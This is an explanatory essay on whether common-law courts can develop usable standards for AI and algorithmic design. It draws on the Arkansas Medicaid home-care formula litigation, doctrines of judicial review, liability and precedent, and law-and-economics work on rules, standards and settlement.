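# Can courts set standards for AI design through case law?

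## What it means for a court to review a technical decision

Case law is law that judges make by deciding disputes and giving reasons for the result. In common law systems such as those of the United States and England, later courts follow, refine or reject those reasons, and a general standard can develop over many cases without a legislature writing it. Much of the law on medical error and dangerous products developed this way. Judges now face disputes about artificial intelligence, some of which depend on a technical decision. This is a choice someone made in building or running a system, such as which data to train it on, how to validate it, where to set an error threshold or which safeguards to leave out. It is unclear whether judges who decide such disputes one at a time can produce standards that engineers can use, and do so soon enough to matter.

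Courts mostly review ex post, after someone has made a decision or suffered an injury. The main alternative is the ex ante rule, which a legislature or agency writes before harm occurs. Case law operates whether or not anyone has written such rules, so a country does not simply choose between them. In *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture he gave while a justice of California's Supreme Court, Cuéllar (2019) argued that American society already regulates AI through the ordinary law of injuries, contracts and property, even where no statute mentions the technology.

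### A formula for hours of care

Arkansas offers a small, well-documented example. Under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, the state pays for aides who help severely disabled people wash, eat and move about at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and judged how many hours of help they needed. That January, the state began to set the hours by formula, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. An assessor completes a questionnaire, the formula uses the answers to assign the person to a tier, and each tier carries a fixed number of hours, with no room for the nurse's discretion, according to Midpage, a legal research service. Recipients who sued alleged an average cut of 43 percent, according to Justia's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The formula is far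 simpler than a modern AI model, so its parts are easier to see.

Several of those parts are technical choices, such as which answers count and how much weight each one gets. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) compares the closely related formulas that four states and Washington, DC use to decide who qualifies for home care at all. All five use the same questionnaire of more than 250 questions, but each formula draws on different questions and weights them differently, so the same answers can qualify a person in one place but not another. The time window is another choice. For bathing or dressing, the assessor records the most help a person needed in the past three days, so someone whose pain flares up every other week may look independent.

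Validation is another technical matter that is easy to get wrong. Researchers have tested the questionnaire by checking whether two assessors rate the same person alike and whether the ratings agree with older scales. Neither check shows whether the formula that processes the ratings gives sensible results, yet Osman and colleagues found agencies and vendors acting as though these checks did. Errors can also occur in implementation. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reported that the vendor in Arkansas had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

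Other choices in the same system are matters of policy that testing cannot settle, such as how much the state should spend on home care, whether a nurse may overrule the formula, and whether people who already receive care should keep their hours or lose them gradually. The federal Medicaid agency told Arkansas that it would not approve professional discretion as a method, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs such systems, said he recommends either letting current recipients keep their hours or reducing them gradually, and that Arkansas officials ignored this advice, according to the Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*.

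Setting a threshold is both a technical decision and a decision about who gets care. A single extra point in Arkansas's scoring, for a recent fever or an open pressure sore, could make a huge difference to the result, according to Slashdot's *When a Wildly Irrational Algorithm Makes Crucial Healthcare Decisions*. When Missouri proposed a new eligibility formula in 2018, Osman and colleagues' organization, the advocacy group Upturn, worked with local lawyers and estimated that 66 percent of current recipients would lose their eligibility. A consultant estimated that 19 percent would lose it under a later draft. Osman and colleagues conclude from this that the formulas are political tools and that no good ones exist. Their comparison doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because whether the software handles cerebral palsy as its designers intended has a right answer under any budget.

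Judges seldom see these choices. Engineers manage complexity by defining each component through its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything outside it. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, point out that where engineers draw this boundary also affects who gets blamed. The designer of a care formula takes the assessor's ratings as given, so the assessor is held responsible for a bad rating. Over time people forget that someone chose the boundary, and a court sees the finished system as a black box. Litigants then have to uncover the choices themselves. Lawyers discovered the diabetes error, for example, only during the lawsuit.

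### Three routes into court

A technical decision usually reaches a judge when someone challenges a public body's decision, someone sues for damages, or the parties to a case disagree over whether the court may hear technical evidence. The burden of proof, meaning the duty to establish a point or lose on it, falls differently in each situation.

Most challenges to US federal agency decisions are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes the steps. The challenger must identify a specific, final action with legal consequences, such as a rule or a sanction, because courts will not take over the general running of a program. The judge then applies a standard of review, which sets how closely the court examines the decision, from near-complete deference to a fresh judgment.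 For most technical choices, the judge asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily. This test is deferential, though lawyers call its more searching form hard-look review. The judge may not substitute a personal view for the agency's, but can set the decision aside if the agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Courts sometimes defer even more when an agency makes a scientific or technical prediction.

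The challenger must show such a flaw. But the agency must have given its reasons when it decided, because the judge considers only those reasons and may not supply better ones. A person whose hours a formula had cut would therefore not need to design a better formula. It might be enough to show that officials never considered how the formula treats people with cerebral palsy. The officials could then consider that question, record their answer and adopt the same formula again.

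The Arkansas suit, brought under the state's own procedure act, involved even less review of the engineering. In May 2018 the trial court found that the state's public notice had not disclosed the nature and significance of the new method, and barred the formula until the state adopted it properly. The recipients won without any ruling on the formula's weights, tiers or validation.

A claim for damages requires more of the injured person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff who alleges negligence must ordinarily prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty, that the defendant breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. In most civil cases, proving something means showing that it is more likely than not. Suppose a woman falls at home after a formula cuts her hours,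 and she sues the vendor. She must establish the standard of care, which is the level of precaution the law expects of someone in the vendor's position, and show that the vendor fell short of it. She must also show that she would not have fallen with her old hours and that the vendor could have foreseen the harm. If she lost only money, many courts would be reluctant to hear the negligence claim.

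She might instead sue under products liability, where she need not prove carelessness but must prove that a commercial seller sold a product that was already defective and that the defect caused her injury. In a case like hers, she would allege a design defect, which is a flaw in the intended design rather than a mistake in making one unit. Under either theory, she needs to know what happened inside the system. Cuéllar observes that the idea of reasonable care assumes that a court can see enough of the context to judge what was reasonable, which may not be possible when the model is opaque.

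Disputes over evidence arise inside other lawsuits, and here the burden falls on whoever wants to use the evidence. If the woman calls a statistician to testify that the formula underestimates need, she must meet federal Rule 702, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* reproduces as amended in 2023. She must show the judge it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that reliable methods produced it, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. The vendor carries the same burden if it calls an expert to defend the formula. US lawyers call this test the Daubert standard, after a 1993 Supreme Court case. The judge decides only whether a method is sound enough for the court to hear about it, but a plaintiff whose expert is excluded often loses the case.

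### From one ruling to a standard

Suppose a judge reviews the engineering itself and holds that a state may not use a care formula without first testing it on people with each common diagnosis. That ruling binds the parties. Its effect on other cases depends on precedent, the practice by which earlier rulings govern later ones. A court must follow binding precedent, but may follow persuasive precedent if it finds the reasoning convincing.

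*Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a guide for law students at Georgetown University, explains which courts' decisions bind which others in the American federal system. The 94 district courts, at the lowest level, hold trials, and their decisions bind no other court. If the losing side appeals, the case goes to a court of appeals, whose decision binds the district courts in its region but not the other courts of appeals. Only the Supreme Court can bind all federal courts. A testing requirement might therefore apply in one part of the country for years even though a court elsewhere has rejected it.

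Even an appeal does not guarantee a binding rule. Federal appeals courts treat their unpublished opinions as non-binding, as the law firm Robins Kaplan (2016) notes. The form of the appeal also matters. When the Arkansas case reached the state's supreme court in 2017, the justices were reviewing a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs. They upheld it because the trial judge had not abused his discretion in finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed. Under such a holding, another judge could reach the opposite result on similar facts.

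Damages claims for injuries fall mostly under state law, and each state has its own courts. Federal rulings on a state's law do not bind that state's judges, and no higher court can impose a single American rule on what a careful developer must do. States will arrive at the same rule only if judges in one state read an opinion from another, find it sensible and adopt it, which makes the quality of the written reasons unusually important.

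This is also why a settlement adds little to case law. Idaho had built its own care formula on data so poor that the state discarded most of it, and the dispute ended with the state agreeing to improve the system. That agreement may have helped thousands of people or very few, but it binds only those who signed it and contains no court's answer to the legal question. Many settlements are also confidential. Rulings that a judge issued before the parties settled can survive as persuasive precedent, but they often concern whether the claim could go ahead and seldom whether the design was sound.

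A jury verdict without reasons has a similar defect. Jurors who hear that a vendor used poor data, skipped a validation study and ignored complaints may award damages without saying which failure persuaded them. The next vendor learns that such a case can be expensive and may well become more careful, but it doesn't learn what to change. A judge can reduce this problem by having the jury answer written questions, or by explaining in an opinion why the evidence was enough to support the verdict.

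### When a standard is usable, and when it is too late

A legal requirement is a usable standard if it is specific, general, followed by other courts and open to revision. It is specific if an engineer can act on it. "Take reasonable care in designing a benefits formula" is not specific enough, because nobody can test a formula against it. A requirement is general if it applies beyond the case that produced it, unlike an order to restore one person's hours. A duty to compare a formula's results with independent clinical judgments, diagnosis by diagnosis, before using the formula would be both specific and general. Other courts would still have to follow it for a vendor selling in ten states to rely on it, and courts would have to be able to revise it once somebody devised a better test.

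These qualities are hard to combine. A precise requirement goes out of date faster than a vague one, and the more firmly courts follow it, the harder it is to change. Wayne and colleagues note that a court needs a better reason than disagreement to overturn its own past decision. But it may consider how workable the old rule has proved and what has happened since, so a change in technology can count in favor of overturning it.

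A standard is fast enough if it arrives while the type of system it concerns is still in use, even if the particular version is not. In Arkansas, the plaintiffs obtained their temporary order about thirteen months after the formula took effect, and the ruling for all recipients took twenty-eight months. The state moved to a new system in 2019, so the courts were only just in time to stop that formula. A sound ruling on how to validate care formulas would have stayed useful much longer, because states went on using formulas of the same general type. If developers replace a whole approach within two or three years, a ruling on how to validate it also loses its value.

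### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Legal and economic theory can identify the conditions under which case-by-case decisions should produce good rules, such as enough disputes reaching judgment, but it cannot establish that those conditions hold for AI. History comes closer to showing whether they do. Judges have reviewed agencies' technical models for decades, and their opinions show what generalists can do with such material, although an agency has to compile a record of its reasons and a private company usually does not. The law on expert evidence shows whether judges can turn a vague word like "reliable" into workable criteria, but a method fit for the courtroom may still be a poor basis for a product.

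Counts of court decisions show how often an issue comes up and who wins. They leave out disputes that people settled or never filed, and they give an obscure ruling the same weight as an influential one. Experiments and surveys can measure whether judges understand an error rate or spot a bad study, but they cannot easily reproduce a real case, in which opposing lawyers have months to explain the point and attack each other's experts.

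Early rulings on algorithmic decisions are the most direct evidence of what courts will demand, but there are few of them, and many concern governments, which owe duties of fairness that companies do not. Lawsuits over AI products fill part of that gap, but so far they contain mostly allegations, and a judge who lets a claim proceed has not found that the design was defective. The time that past cases and rulemakings took suggests a range for future delays but doesn't predict how long the next dispute will take. The text of ex ante rules is good evidence of what their drafters wanted, but not of whether anyone complies.

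## Arguments for and against leaving standards to case law

The simplest argument for relying on courts is that they are already operating. Cuéllar calls the common law a backstop for technologies not covered by a specific statute, and it is also hard to displace. Congress can override state injury law, but even the AV START Act, a broad bill on self-driving cars that senators considered in 2017 and 2018, would have let state courts keep hearing injury claims.

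Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators should rarely write laws for a particular technology and that courts applying general law should take the lead. One of his examples is defamation by chatbot. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, although no person wrote the sentence. American defamation law can handle this because liability depends on publishing a false and damaging statement with some degree of fault, regardless of who or what wrote it. In 1983 a Georgia court dealt with a phone directory that had changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear." By the same reasoning, a chatbot's developer is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the developer learned of it and kept publishing it.

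Existing law can identify who might have to pay, but it gives engineers much less guidance on what to do. According to Dickinson, a chatbot's design is defective if a better one was available. Someone still has to decide what makes a design better, for example how many false statements are tolerable and how many truthful answers a developer should give up to prevent them.

The gap is wider when nobody can trace the failure. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. Dickinson lists several options for a court. It could leave the loss with the victim and the victim's insurer. If such accidents ordinarily happen only through negligence, it could presume that the manufacturer was careless and make the manufacturer prove otherwise. Or it could impose strict liability, so that the manufacturer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under fully strict liability,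 judges would never need to evaluate the design. The manufacturer would expect to pay for accidents and decide for itself which precautions are worth the money. That might prevent many injuries, but it would not produce a usable standard.

### What legislators and judges can know

Dickinson's main objection to technology-specific statutes comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much of the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among individuals and that some of it does not exist until they make a choice. To regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would have to understand sensors and software, as well as how people drive in each town, how much risk those people accept and how the local weather affects the roads. A statute written without this knowledge would make guesses legally binding. Dickinson cites early elevator laws as a warning. Many states barred anyone under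 eighteen from operating an elevator that traveled faster than 200 feet per minute, and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Outdated laws like these are easy to find, but they don't show how many accidents the laws prevented when they were new.

Courts have the advantage of deciding after the event, on known facts, with each side trying to expose the weaknesses in the other's account. But a judge learns about only one accident. Once an appeals court's ruling binds everyone in its region, it is also a central decision based on partial knowledge, and most of the people it governs took no part in the case. Still, a mistaken ruling at first applies only in that region, and courts elsewhere can look at the result and refuse to follow it.

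Dickinson also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it. A large company may gain a great deal from a favorable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to organize against it, so established firms can end up with rules that keep out competitors. His third objection is ossification, in which procedural demands and the threat of court challenges slow agency rulemaking. Agency lawyers draft rules with possible lawsuits in mind, and officials who have got a rule through the process are reluctant to reopen it. Scholars who have tried to measure ossification disagree about how serious it is. The objection also counts against courts, since fear of judges is one reason agencies move slowly.

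The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, is Dickinson's longest example of a technology-specific law that went wrong. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to exceed one's "authorized access" to certain government computers, and in 1996 it extended the law to nearly every computer on the internet. An employee who checked private email at work, against company policy, might then have been committing a federal crime. Federal appeals courts disagreed about this for decades. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a person who is entitled to obtain information does not violate this provision by using it for an improper purpose.

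Dickinson's example reflects at least as badly on courts as on Congress. Congress wrote a poor statute, and judges had to work with its words. But the words were broad, and Dickinson recommends broad wording because courts can adapt it faster than legislators can amend a detailed rule. Here, the courts left employees and prosecutors in different parts of the country with different interpretations of the statute for most of the internet's commercial history.

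### Looking inside the design

Selbst and colleagues would prefer legislatures and agencies to be the primary regulators of AI. But they argue that judges still have to examine technical decisions, because technology now comes up in every kind of case, and a judge who takes a system as given implicitly accepts its designers' view of who is responsible for what.

Selbst and colleagues' discussion of pretrial risk tools shows what a judge can miss. These tools predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge deciding on bail should be concerned with deliberate flight, but developers have trained tools on all missed court dates, including those of people who simply forgot. A tool can therefore predict its target accurately and still be a poor guide to flight risk. Someone also chose the score above which the tool labels a person high-risk, which sets the balance between wrongly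 flagging people who would have appeared and missing people who would not. Selbst and colleagues concede that judges can hardly investigate all this in a quick bail hearing. They point instead to the stage when officials decide whether to adopt the tool, but scrutiny at that stage is closer to regulating in advance than to regulating case by case.

Judges already try to evaluate technical design in fields where a legal test makes it the central question. After a New Jersey driver died when a utility pole broke into the side of his BMW, experts testified that the front and rear subframes were not connected, that the floor was a thin sheet of metal, and that feasible alternatives would have formed a protective cage. The jury awarded just under $7 million, and the appeals court reviewed the design feature by feature. In software copyright cases, many courts follow a method from *Computer Associates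 v. Altai*, a 1992 appeals ruling. The judge breaks a program into levels of generality, removes whatever is functional, standard or in the public domain, and compares only the creative remainder with the alleged copy.

These cases show that generalist judges will analyze a design in detail when the law requires it and the parties bring experts. How often the judges get it right remains unknown from these cases, and Selbst and colleagues expressly leave that question aside. Even a careful analysis may not become law for anyone else. The BMW opinion, for example, has only a docket number and a database citation, which usually means that a decision is unpublished.

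Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television over the internet, designed its system around a 2008 federal appeals court ruling. The court had held that a cable company did not infringe copyright when it stored programs remotely and sent each recording only to the customer who had requested it. Aereo's engineers therefore filled circuit boards with dime-sized antennas and assigned one to each viewer, so that every transmission would count as private. The design made little engineering sense apart from the precedent. Lower courts split on whether it was legal. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, reasoning that the service resembled cable television and that how it worked internally didn't matter. The case shows that engineers can act on case law, at least when it is clear how to avoid liability, but Aereo made the mistake of relying on a precedent that the Supreme Court had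 not endorsed.

Neither *Altai* nor the BMW case supplies a general test for AI. Cuéllar offers one, under the name "relational non-arbitrariness," to guide courts when people rely on AI for important decisions. He would have them ask:

- Is there some basis on which a person could defend the decision as non-arbitrary?
- Does the system convey to the people using it some of the complexity of the analysis and the competing values at stake?
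- Does the process allow the people involved or affected to deliberate further about the decision?

Arkansas's care formula would have done poorly on the last two questions. A nurse could learn almost nothing from a tier number about the reasons behind it, and lawyers had to sue before anyone found the diabetes error. The questions are good for exposing a bad system, but they are too open to guide an engineer because they don't specify how much complexity a system must convey, or to whom. Cuéllar, as well as Selbst and colleagues, criticizes the Wisconsin court for not pressing such points in *State v. Loomis*, its 2016 ruling on a secret risk score.

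Cuéllar tentatively suggests rewarding developers and users whose systems justify their decisions in terms that an auditor can check. A court might presume that a party relying on such a system took its duties of care seriously, unless the injured person shows otherwise. He compares this to Texas law, which presumes that a product's design was not defective if the manufacturer complied with the applicable federal safety regulations. But a manufacturer in Texas can look up the regulations. If judges had to decide case by case what counts as an adequate explanation, a developer would learn whether it qualified only after someone had sued. The presumption would therefore be more useful alongside a written rule than in place of one. It would also need safeguards against systems optimized to give whatever justification their reviewers find acceptable, a danger that Cuéllar describes.

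### The price of deciding in advance

The choice between general law and written rules depends partly on cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when a legal command gets its content. Officials decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard, such as "use reasonable care," requires afterward. (A "standard" in Kaplow's sense is open-ended, nearly the opposite of a standard engineers could use.) Rules cost more to write, but open standards cost more each time somebody has to predict or apply them.

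Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule on validating care formulas costs $2,000,000 to write and $5,000 per dispute to apply. An open standard costs nothing to write, but each dispute costs $45,000 because the parties need experts to argue about what was reasonable. The rule saves $40,000 per dispute, so it recovers the cost of writing it after 50 disputes, or five a year if it lasts ten years.

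Now suppose the technology changes so quickly that officials must rewrite the rule every two years at full cost. Over ten years, they write five versions for a total of $10,000,000, and the rule saves money only if there are more than 250 disputes in that time, an average of 25 a year.

| Disputes in ten years | Open standard | Rule written once | Rule rewritten every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
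| 50 | $2,250,000 | $2,250,000 | $10,250,000 |
| 100 | $4,500,000 | $2,500,000 | $10,500,000 |
| 250 | $11,250,000 | $3,250,000 | $11,250,000 |
| 400 | $18,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $12,000,000 |

These figures illustrate Dickinson's argument, which is a reasonable one. With 100 disputes, the rule costs little more than half as much as the open standard without rewriting, but more than twice as much with it. This result depends heavily on the cost of revision. If each update cost $400,000 instead of $2,000,000, the rule would become cheaper than the standard after 90 disputes.

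Precedent also changes the total cost, because a standard can become something like a rule as courts apply it. If the first twenty disputes cost $45,000 each and settle what validation requires, and later disputes cost only $5,000 each, a hundred disputes cost $1,300,000, compared with $2,500,000 for a rule written once. This is the best economic argument for incremental case law, and it depends on courts following one another. If five states each need twenty expensive disputes to settle the point, the hundred disputes cost $4,500,000 and the saving disappears. It also disappears if every new generation of systems makes the old rulings irrelevant.

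Counting only disputes leaves out most of the people a law affects. Kaplow also includes the cost to individuals of learning what the law requires before they act. If 200 developers seek legal advice, and a clear rule saves each of them $10,000, the savings cover the rule's $2,000,000 cost before anyone files a suit. He also expects people to follow a rule more closely when they can learn cheaply what it requires. This matters a good deal for AI, where many organizations may make the same technical decision and few will ever reach court. But a bad rule misdirects all 200 developers at once. The figures above exclude the resulting harm, as well as injuries that happen while courts are still working out what an open standard means.

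### The disputes that never reach judgment

Courts can set standards through case law only if someone sues. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether society should control a risk through lawsuits or regulation. The first is whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk. If the company does, the threat of liability lets it use that knowledge to choose its own precautions. The second is administrative cost, which tends to favor lawsuits because the legal system spends money only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator must supervise everyone. The other two, the company's ability to pay for the harm and its chance of being sued, usually favor regulation. A company that cannot pay for the worst harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, as does one that expects to escape suit because the harm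 is spread across many people, appears late or is hard to trace.

Developers normally know far more about their AI systems than any official does, which favors liability over regulation. But a benefits formula that wrongly takes an hour a week from thousands of people may leave each of them with a claim too small for a lawyer to take, and a job applicant rejected by a screening model may never learn that the model existed. Shavell concluded that liability and regulation generally work best together, because each makes up for some of the other's failures. On his analysis, leaving standards to courts alone makes sense only where victims can identify the harm and the defendant can pay for it.

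Even when people sue, most disputes settle, and those that go to trial are not typical of the rest. Priest and Klein (1984) explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $1,000,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $150,000. A plaintiff who sees a 50 percent chance of winning should accept anything above $350,000. A developer who puts the plaintiff's chance at 40 percent should pay up to $550,000 to avoid trial, so they settle. If the plaintiff instead estimates 80 percent and the developer 30, the plaintiff wants at least $650,000, the developer will pay no more than $450,000, and they go to court. In this example, the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the developer's by more than 30 percentage points.

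The easy cases therefore drop out before trial, whichever side they favor. Priest and Klein showed that, if both sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs tend to win about half of the remaining disputes, almost regardless of how strict the law is. This selection is useful up to a point, because judges spend their time where the law is unclear. But it also means that courts may never see the ordinary design failures that everyone recognizes.

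Stakes are often unequal, too. A developer that sells the same system in thirty states has more to lose from a precedent than the plaintiff has to gain. If avoiding an adverse ruling is worth another $300,000 to the developer, it will now pay up to $750,000, and the dispute that was heading for trial settles on good terms for the plaintiff without setting a precedent. Dickinson worries that large companies will capture the agencies that regulate them. These companies can also influence case law, less visibly, by choosing which disputes to settle.

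### Connected problems and accumulating rulings

Some problems are hard for courts to handle no matter how many cases they hear. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) called these problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. He saw adjudication as a process in which the affected parties present proofs and arguments to a judge, and he thought it breaks down when a decision affects many people in shifting ways and they cannot all take part.

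Changing one weight in a care formula can affect people outside the case. If a court orders the state to give more weight to pressure sores, people who have them receive more hours of care. Under a fixed budget, someone else receives fewer, perhaps a person with dementia whom no lawyer represented. Moving the threshold in a screening model has similar effects, because it usually reduces one type of error and increases another. Fuller wrote that almost every dispute has some connections of this kind, and that the question is whether they are significant enough to make adjudication fail. He therefore did not think that judges should avoid every problem that has them.

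His argument suggests that courts are better suited to telling developers what to measure and explain than to choosing a formula's weights. A requirement to test the formula on people with each common diagnosis and publish the results imposes little beyond the cost of testing, whereas choosing the weights shifts care from some people to others. Rulings on measurement and explanation would still be valuable to engineers, but someone else would have to make the most contested choices.

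Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) are more optimistic about what a long series of rulings can do. *The Evolution of Common Law* models appeals judges who have personal preferences and change the law by distinguishing earlier cases, which means finding a relevant fact that the earlier court did not consider. A first judge might make a dog owner's liability depend on how aggressive the dog is. A later judge who dislikes the result might make liability also depend on whether the victim provoked the dog. The second judge may have acted out of sympathy for dog owners, but liability now depends on two relevant facts. In the model, the judges' opposing biases tend to cancel out over many decisions, and the law becomes more precise. The law improves on average, but it reaches the best possible rule only under special conditions.

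This model depends on three conditions that may not hold for AI. First, judges' biases must differ. If most judges misunderstand a validation study in the same way, further rulings will repeat the error, and the BMW and copyright cases are little help in estimating how common that would be. Second, disputes must keep reaching appeals courts, and no theory of settlement can predict how many will do so in a new industry. Third, the hazard must stay roughly the same while the rulings accumulate. The hazard from dogs has done so for centuries, but developers may abandon a type of AI system before a second appeals court has ruled on it.

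## How courts learned to review agencies' technical models

Since the early 1970s, American judges have heard many disputes about the technical predictions behind federal environmental and safety rules. The same agencies returned repeatedly to the same courts, often with the same models, so the conditions for case law were about as favorable as Gennaioli and Shleifer's theory requires. Many of these disputes went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that reviews much of what federal agencies do. Two of its judges, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed about whether judges without scientific training should examine the science at all.

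### Police the procedure or study the record

The disagreement surfaced in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Congress had ordered carmakers to cut two pollutants by 90 percent by 1975, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could allow an extra year if the technology was not available. The companies asked for the year, and the EPA refused. No test car had yet met the limits after driving the required 50,000 miles. The agency had predicted 50,000-mile performance from shorter tests, using assumptions about how quickly emission controls would wear out and how much lead the fuel would contain. Leventhal, writing for the court, examined these assumptions and found that the EPA had not shown its method to be reliable. The agency reconsidered and granted the extra year, with weaker interim limits.

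Bazelon agreed with the result but not with the way Leventhal had reached it. He did not believe Congress wanted judges to settle statistical and mechanical disputes. He would have sent the case back so that the companies could cross-examine the agency's witnesses.

The two judges returned to the question in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline, under a statute covering fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. No single study proved the danger. Five judges reviewed the evidence at length and upheld the order, while four dissented. In a separate opinion, Bazelon warned against scientific review by "technically illiterate judges" and argued that courts should make agencies expose their reasoning to outside criticism. Leventhal answered that Congress had given agencies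 wide powers on the understanding that courts would supervise them, so judges had to learn enough science to do it.

Bazelon's approach is easier for judges to apply, but an agency can hold an exemplary hearing and still adopt a bad formula. Judges who follow Leventhal's approach can catch a bad formula, but only if they understand it.

### What the Supreme Court settled

The Supreme Court ruled out much of Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978). He had written an opinion rejecting a nuclear regulator's rule on the environmental effects of spent fuel, largely because the regulator's procedures had not tested its evidence well enough. The justices held unanimously that courts generally may not make agencies follow procedures beyond those the law requires. So a judge today who thinks an agency should have commissioned an independent audit of its AI software usually cannot order one just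 because it would improve the agency's procedure.

The same nuclear rule returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas* (1983). The regulator had assumed that waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful, though nobody could verify this over the thousands of years involved. The justices upheld the assumption. The regulator had acknowledged the uncertainty, and the Court wrote that judges should be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science in its own field.

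Less than three weeks later, the Court took a much harder look at an agency's reasoning in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The dispute concerned passive restraints, meaning airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people who do nothing to protect themselves. Federal officials had required them in new cars and then withdrawn the requirement. The Court explained that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to the choice it makes. McGarity and Wagner (2003), in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, quote the resulting test, under which a court must set a decision aside if the agency did any of the following:

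- It relied on considerations that Congress did not mean it to use.
- It entirely overlooked an important aspect of the problem.
- It gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence it had.
- It reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

The officials had withdrawn the rule because carmakers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could detach, and they doubted that such belts would be used much more than ordinary ones. All nine justices found that the agency had overlooked an obvious alternative, requiring airbags. Five also rejected its reasoning about belts. Surveys showed that drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The agency replied that the surveys might not predict what other drivers would do, because many of those surveyed had chosen automatic belts and their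 cars would not start until the belt was fastened. This was a reasonable objection, but the majority pointed out that a detachable automatic belt, unlike a manual one, stays in place until someone removes it. The agency had not considered how that difference would affect belt use, though four justices thought its explanation on this point was adequate.

| Date | The passive-restraint rule |
|---|---|
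| 1969 | The Department of Transportation proposes passive restraints |
| 1972 | It requires them in all new cars from August 1975; an appeals court accepts the idea but objects to the specifications for the crash-test dummy |
| 1976 | The department suspends the requirement in favor of a demonstration program |
| 1977 | A new administration reinstates it, with a phase-in over the 1982–84 model years |
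| 1981 | The next administration withdraws it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the withdrawal |
| 1984 | The department orders a new phase-in from 1986 to 1989, to be canceled if enough states pass seat-belt laws |
| 1991 | Congress passes a law requiring airbags |
| September 1997 | Airbags become compulsory in all new passenger cars, with light trucks following a year later |

Airbags took 28 years to go from the first proposal to every new car. Changes of administration and industry opposition caused more of the delay than judges did. The 1983 ruling kept the idea under consideration when the government wanted to drop it, and probably saved many lives. But it did not specify what engineers had to build. The department could have kept the rule withdrawn if it had found better reasons, and Congress eventually wrote the specific requirement.

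### One model that failed and one that passed

Cases about computer models are the closest precedent for AI, because judges had to decide whether an agency could rely on a calculation that simplified the world and was sometimes wrong. The D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994) concerned MDI, an ingredient of polyurethane foam. Congress had listed 189 hazardous air pollutants and told the EPA to identify those that might be highly dangerous even in small quantities.

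The EPA used one generic model for every pollutant. It assumed that a factory released ten tons of the pollutant a year, as a gas at 20°C, from a single ten-meter smokestack in average weather. The modeled concentration near the factory was therefore always the same, 5.02 micrograms per cubic meter. The EPA then looked up the concentration of each pollutant that a person could breathe for 70 years without harm, and labeled the pollutant high-risk if the modeled concentration was at least ten times that level. For MDI the safe level was 0.05 micrograms per cubic meter, so the modeled concentration was about 100 times as high.

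But MDI is a solid at 20°C. The manufacturers showed that it evaporates very little and usually spreads as fine particles, which they argued would settle quickly. The EPA replied that factories probably released it at higher temperatures, although the evidence showed that it was still solid at 37°C. The agency had originally planned a "reality check," to consider only pollutants that at least one factory emitted more than ten tons of a year. It dropped the check because small factories did not report their emissions. When the manufacturers then presented data showing that no factory emitted that much MDI, the agency dismissed the data as irrelevant.

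The D.C. Circuit accepted that models must simplify, and held that an agency may choose convenient assumptions and need not justify its model afresh for every chemical. But an agency acts arbitrarily if its model has "no rational relationship" to the known behavior of what it represents. The court struck down the high-risk label on this ground and on a separate one about the health evidence. It added that the more rigidly an agency applies a model, the more closely a court will examine its response to specific evidence that the model fits poorly. The court rejected another of the manufacturers' objections, that MDI leaks from many points in a factory rather than from one stack, because the manufacturers had no specific evidence that MDI was unusual in this way.

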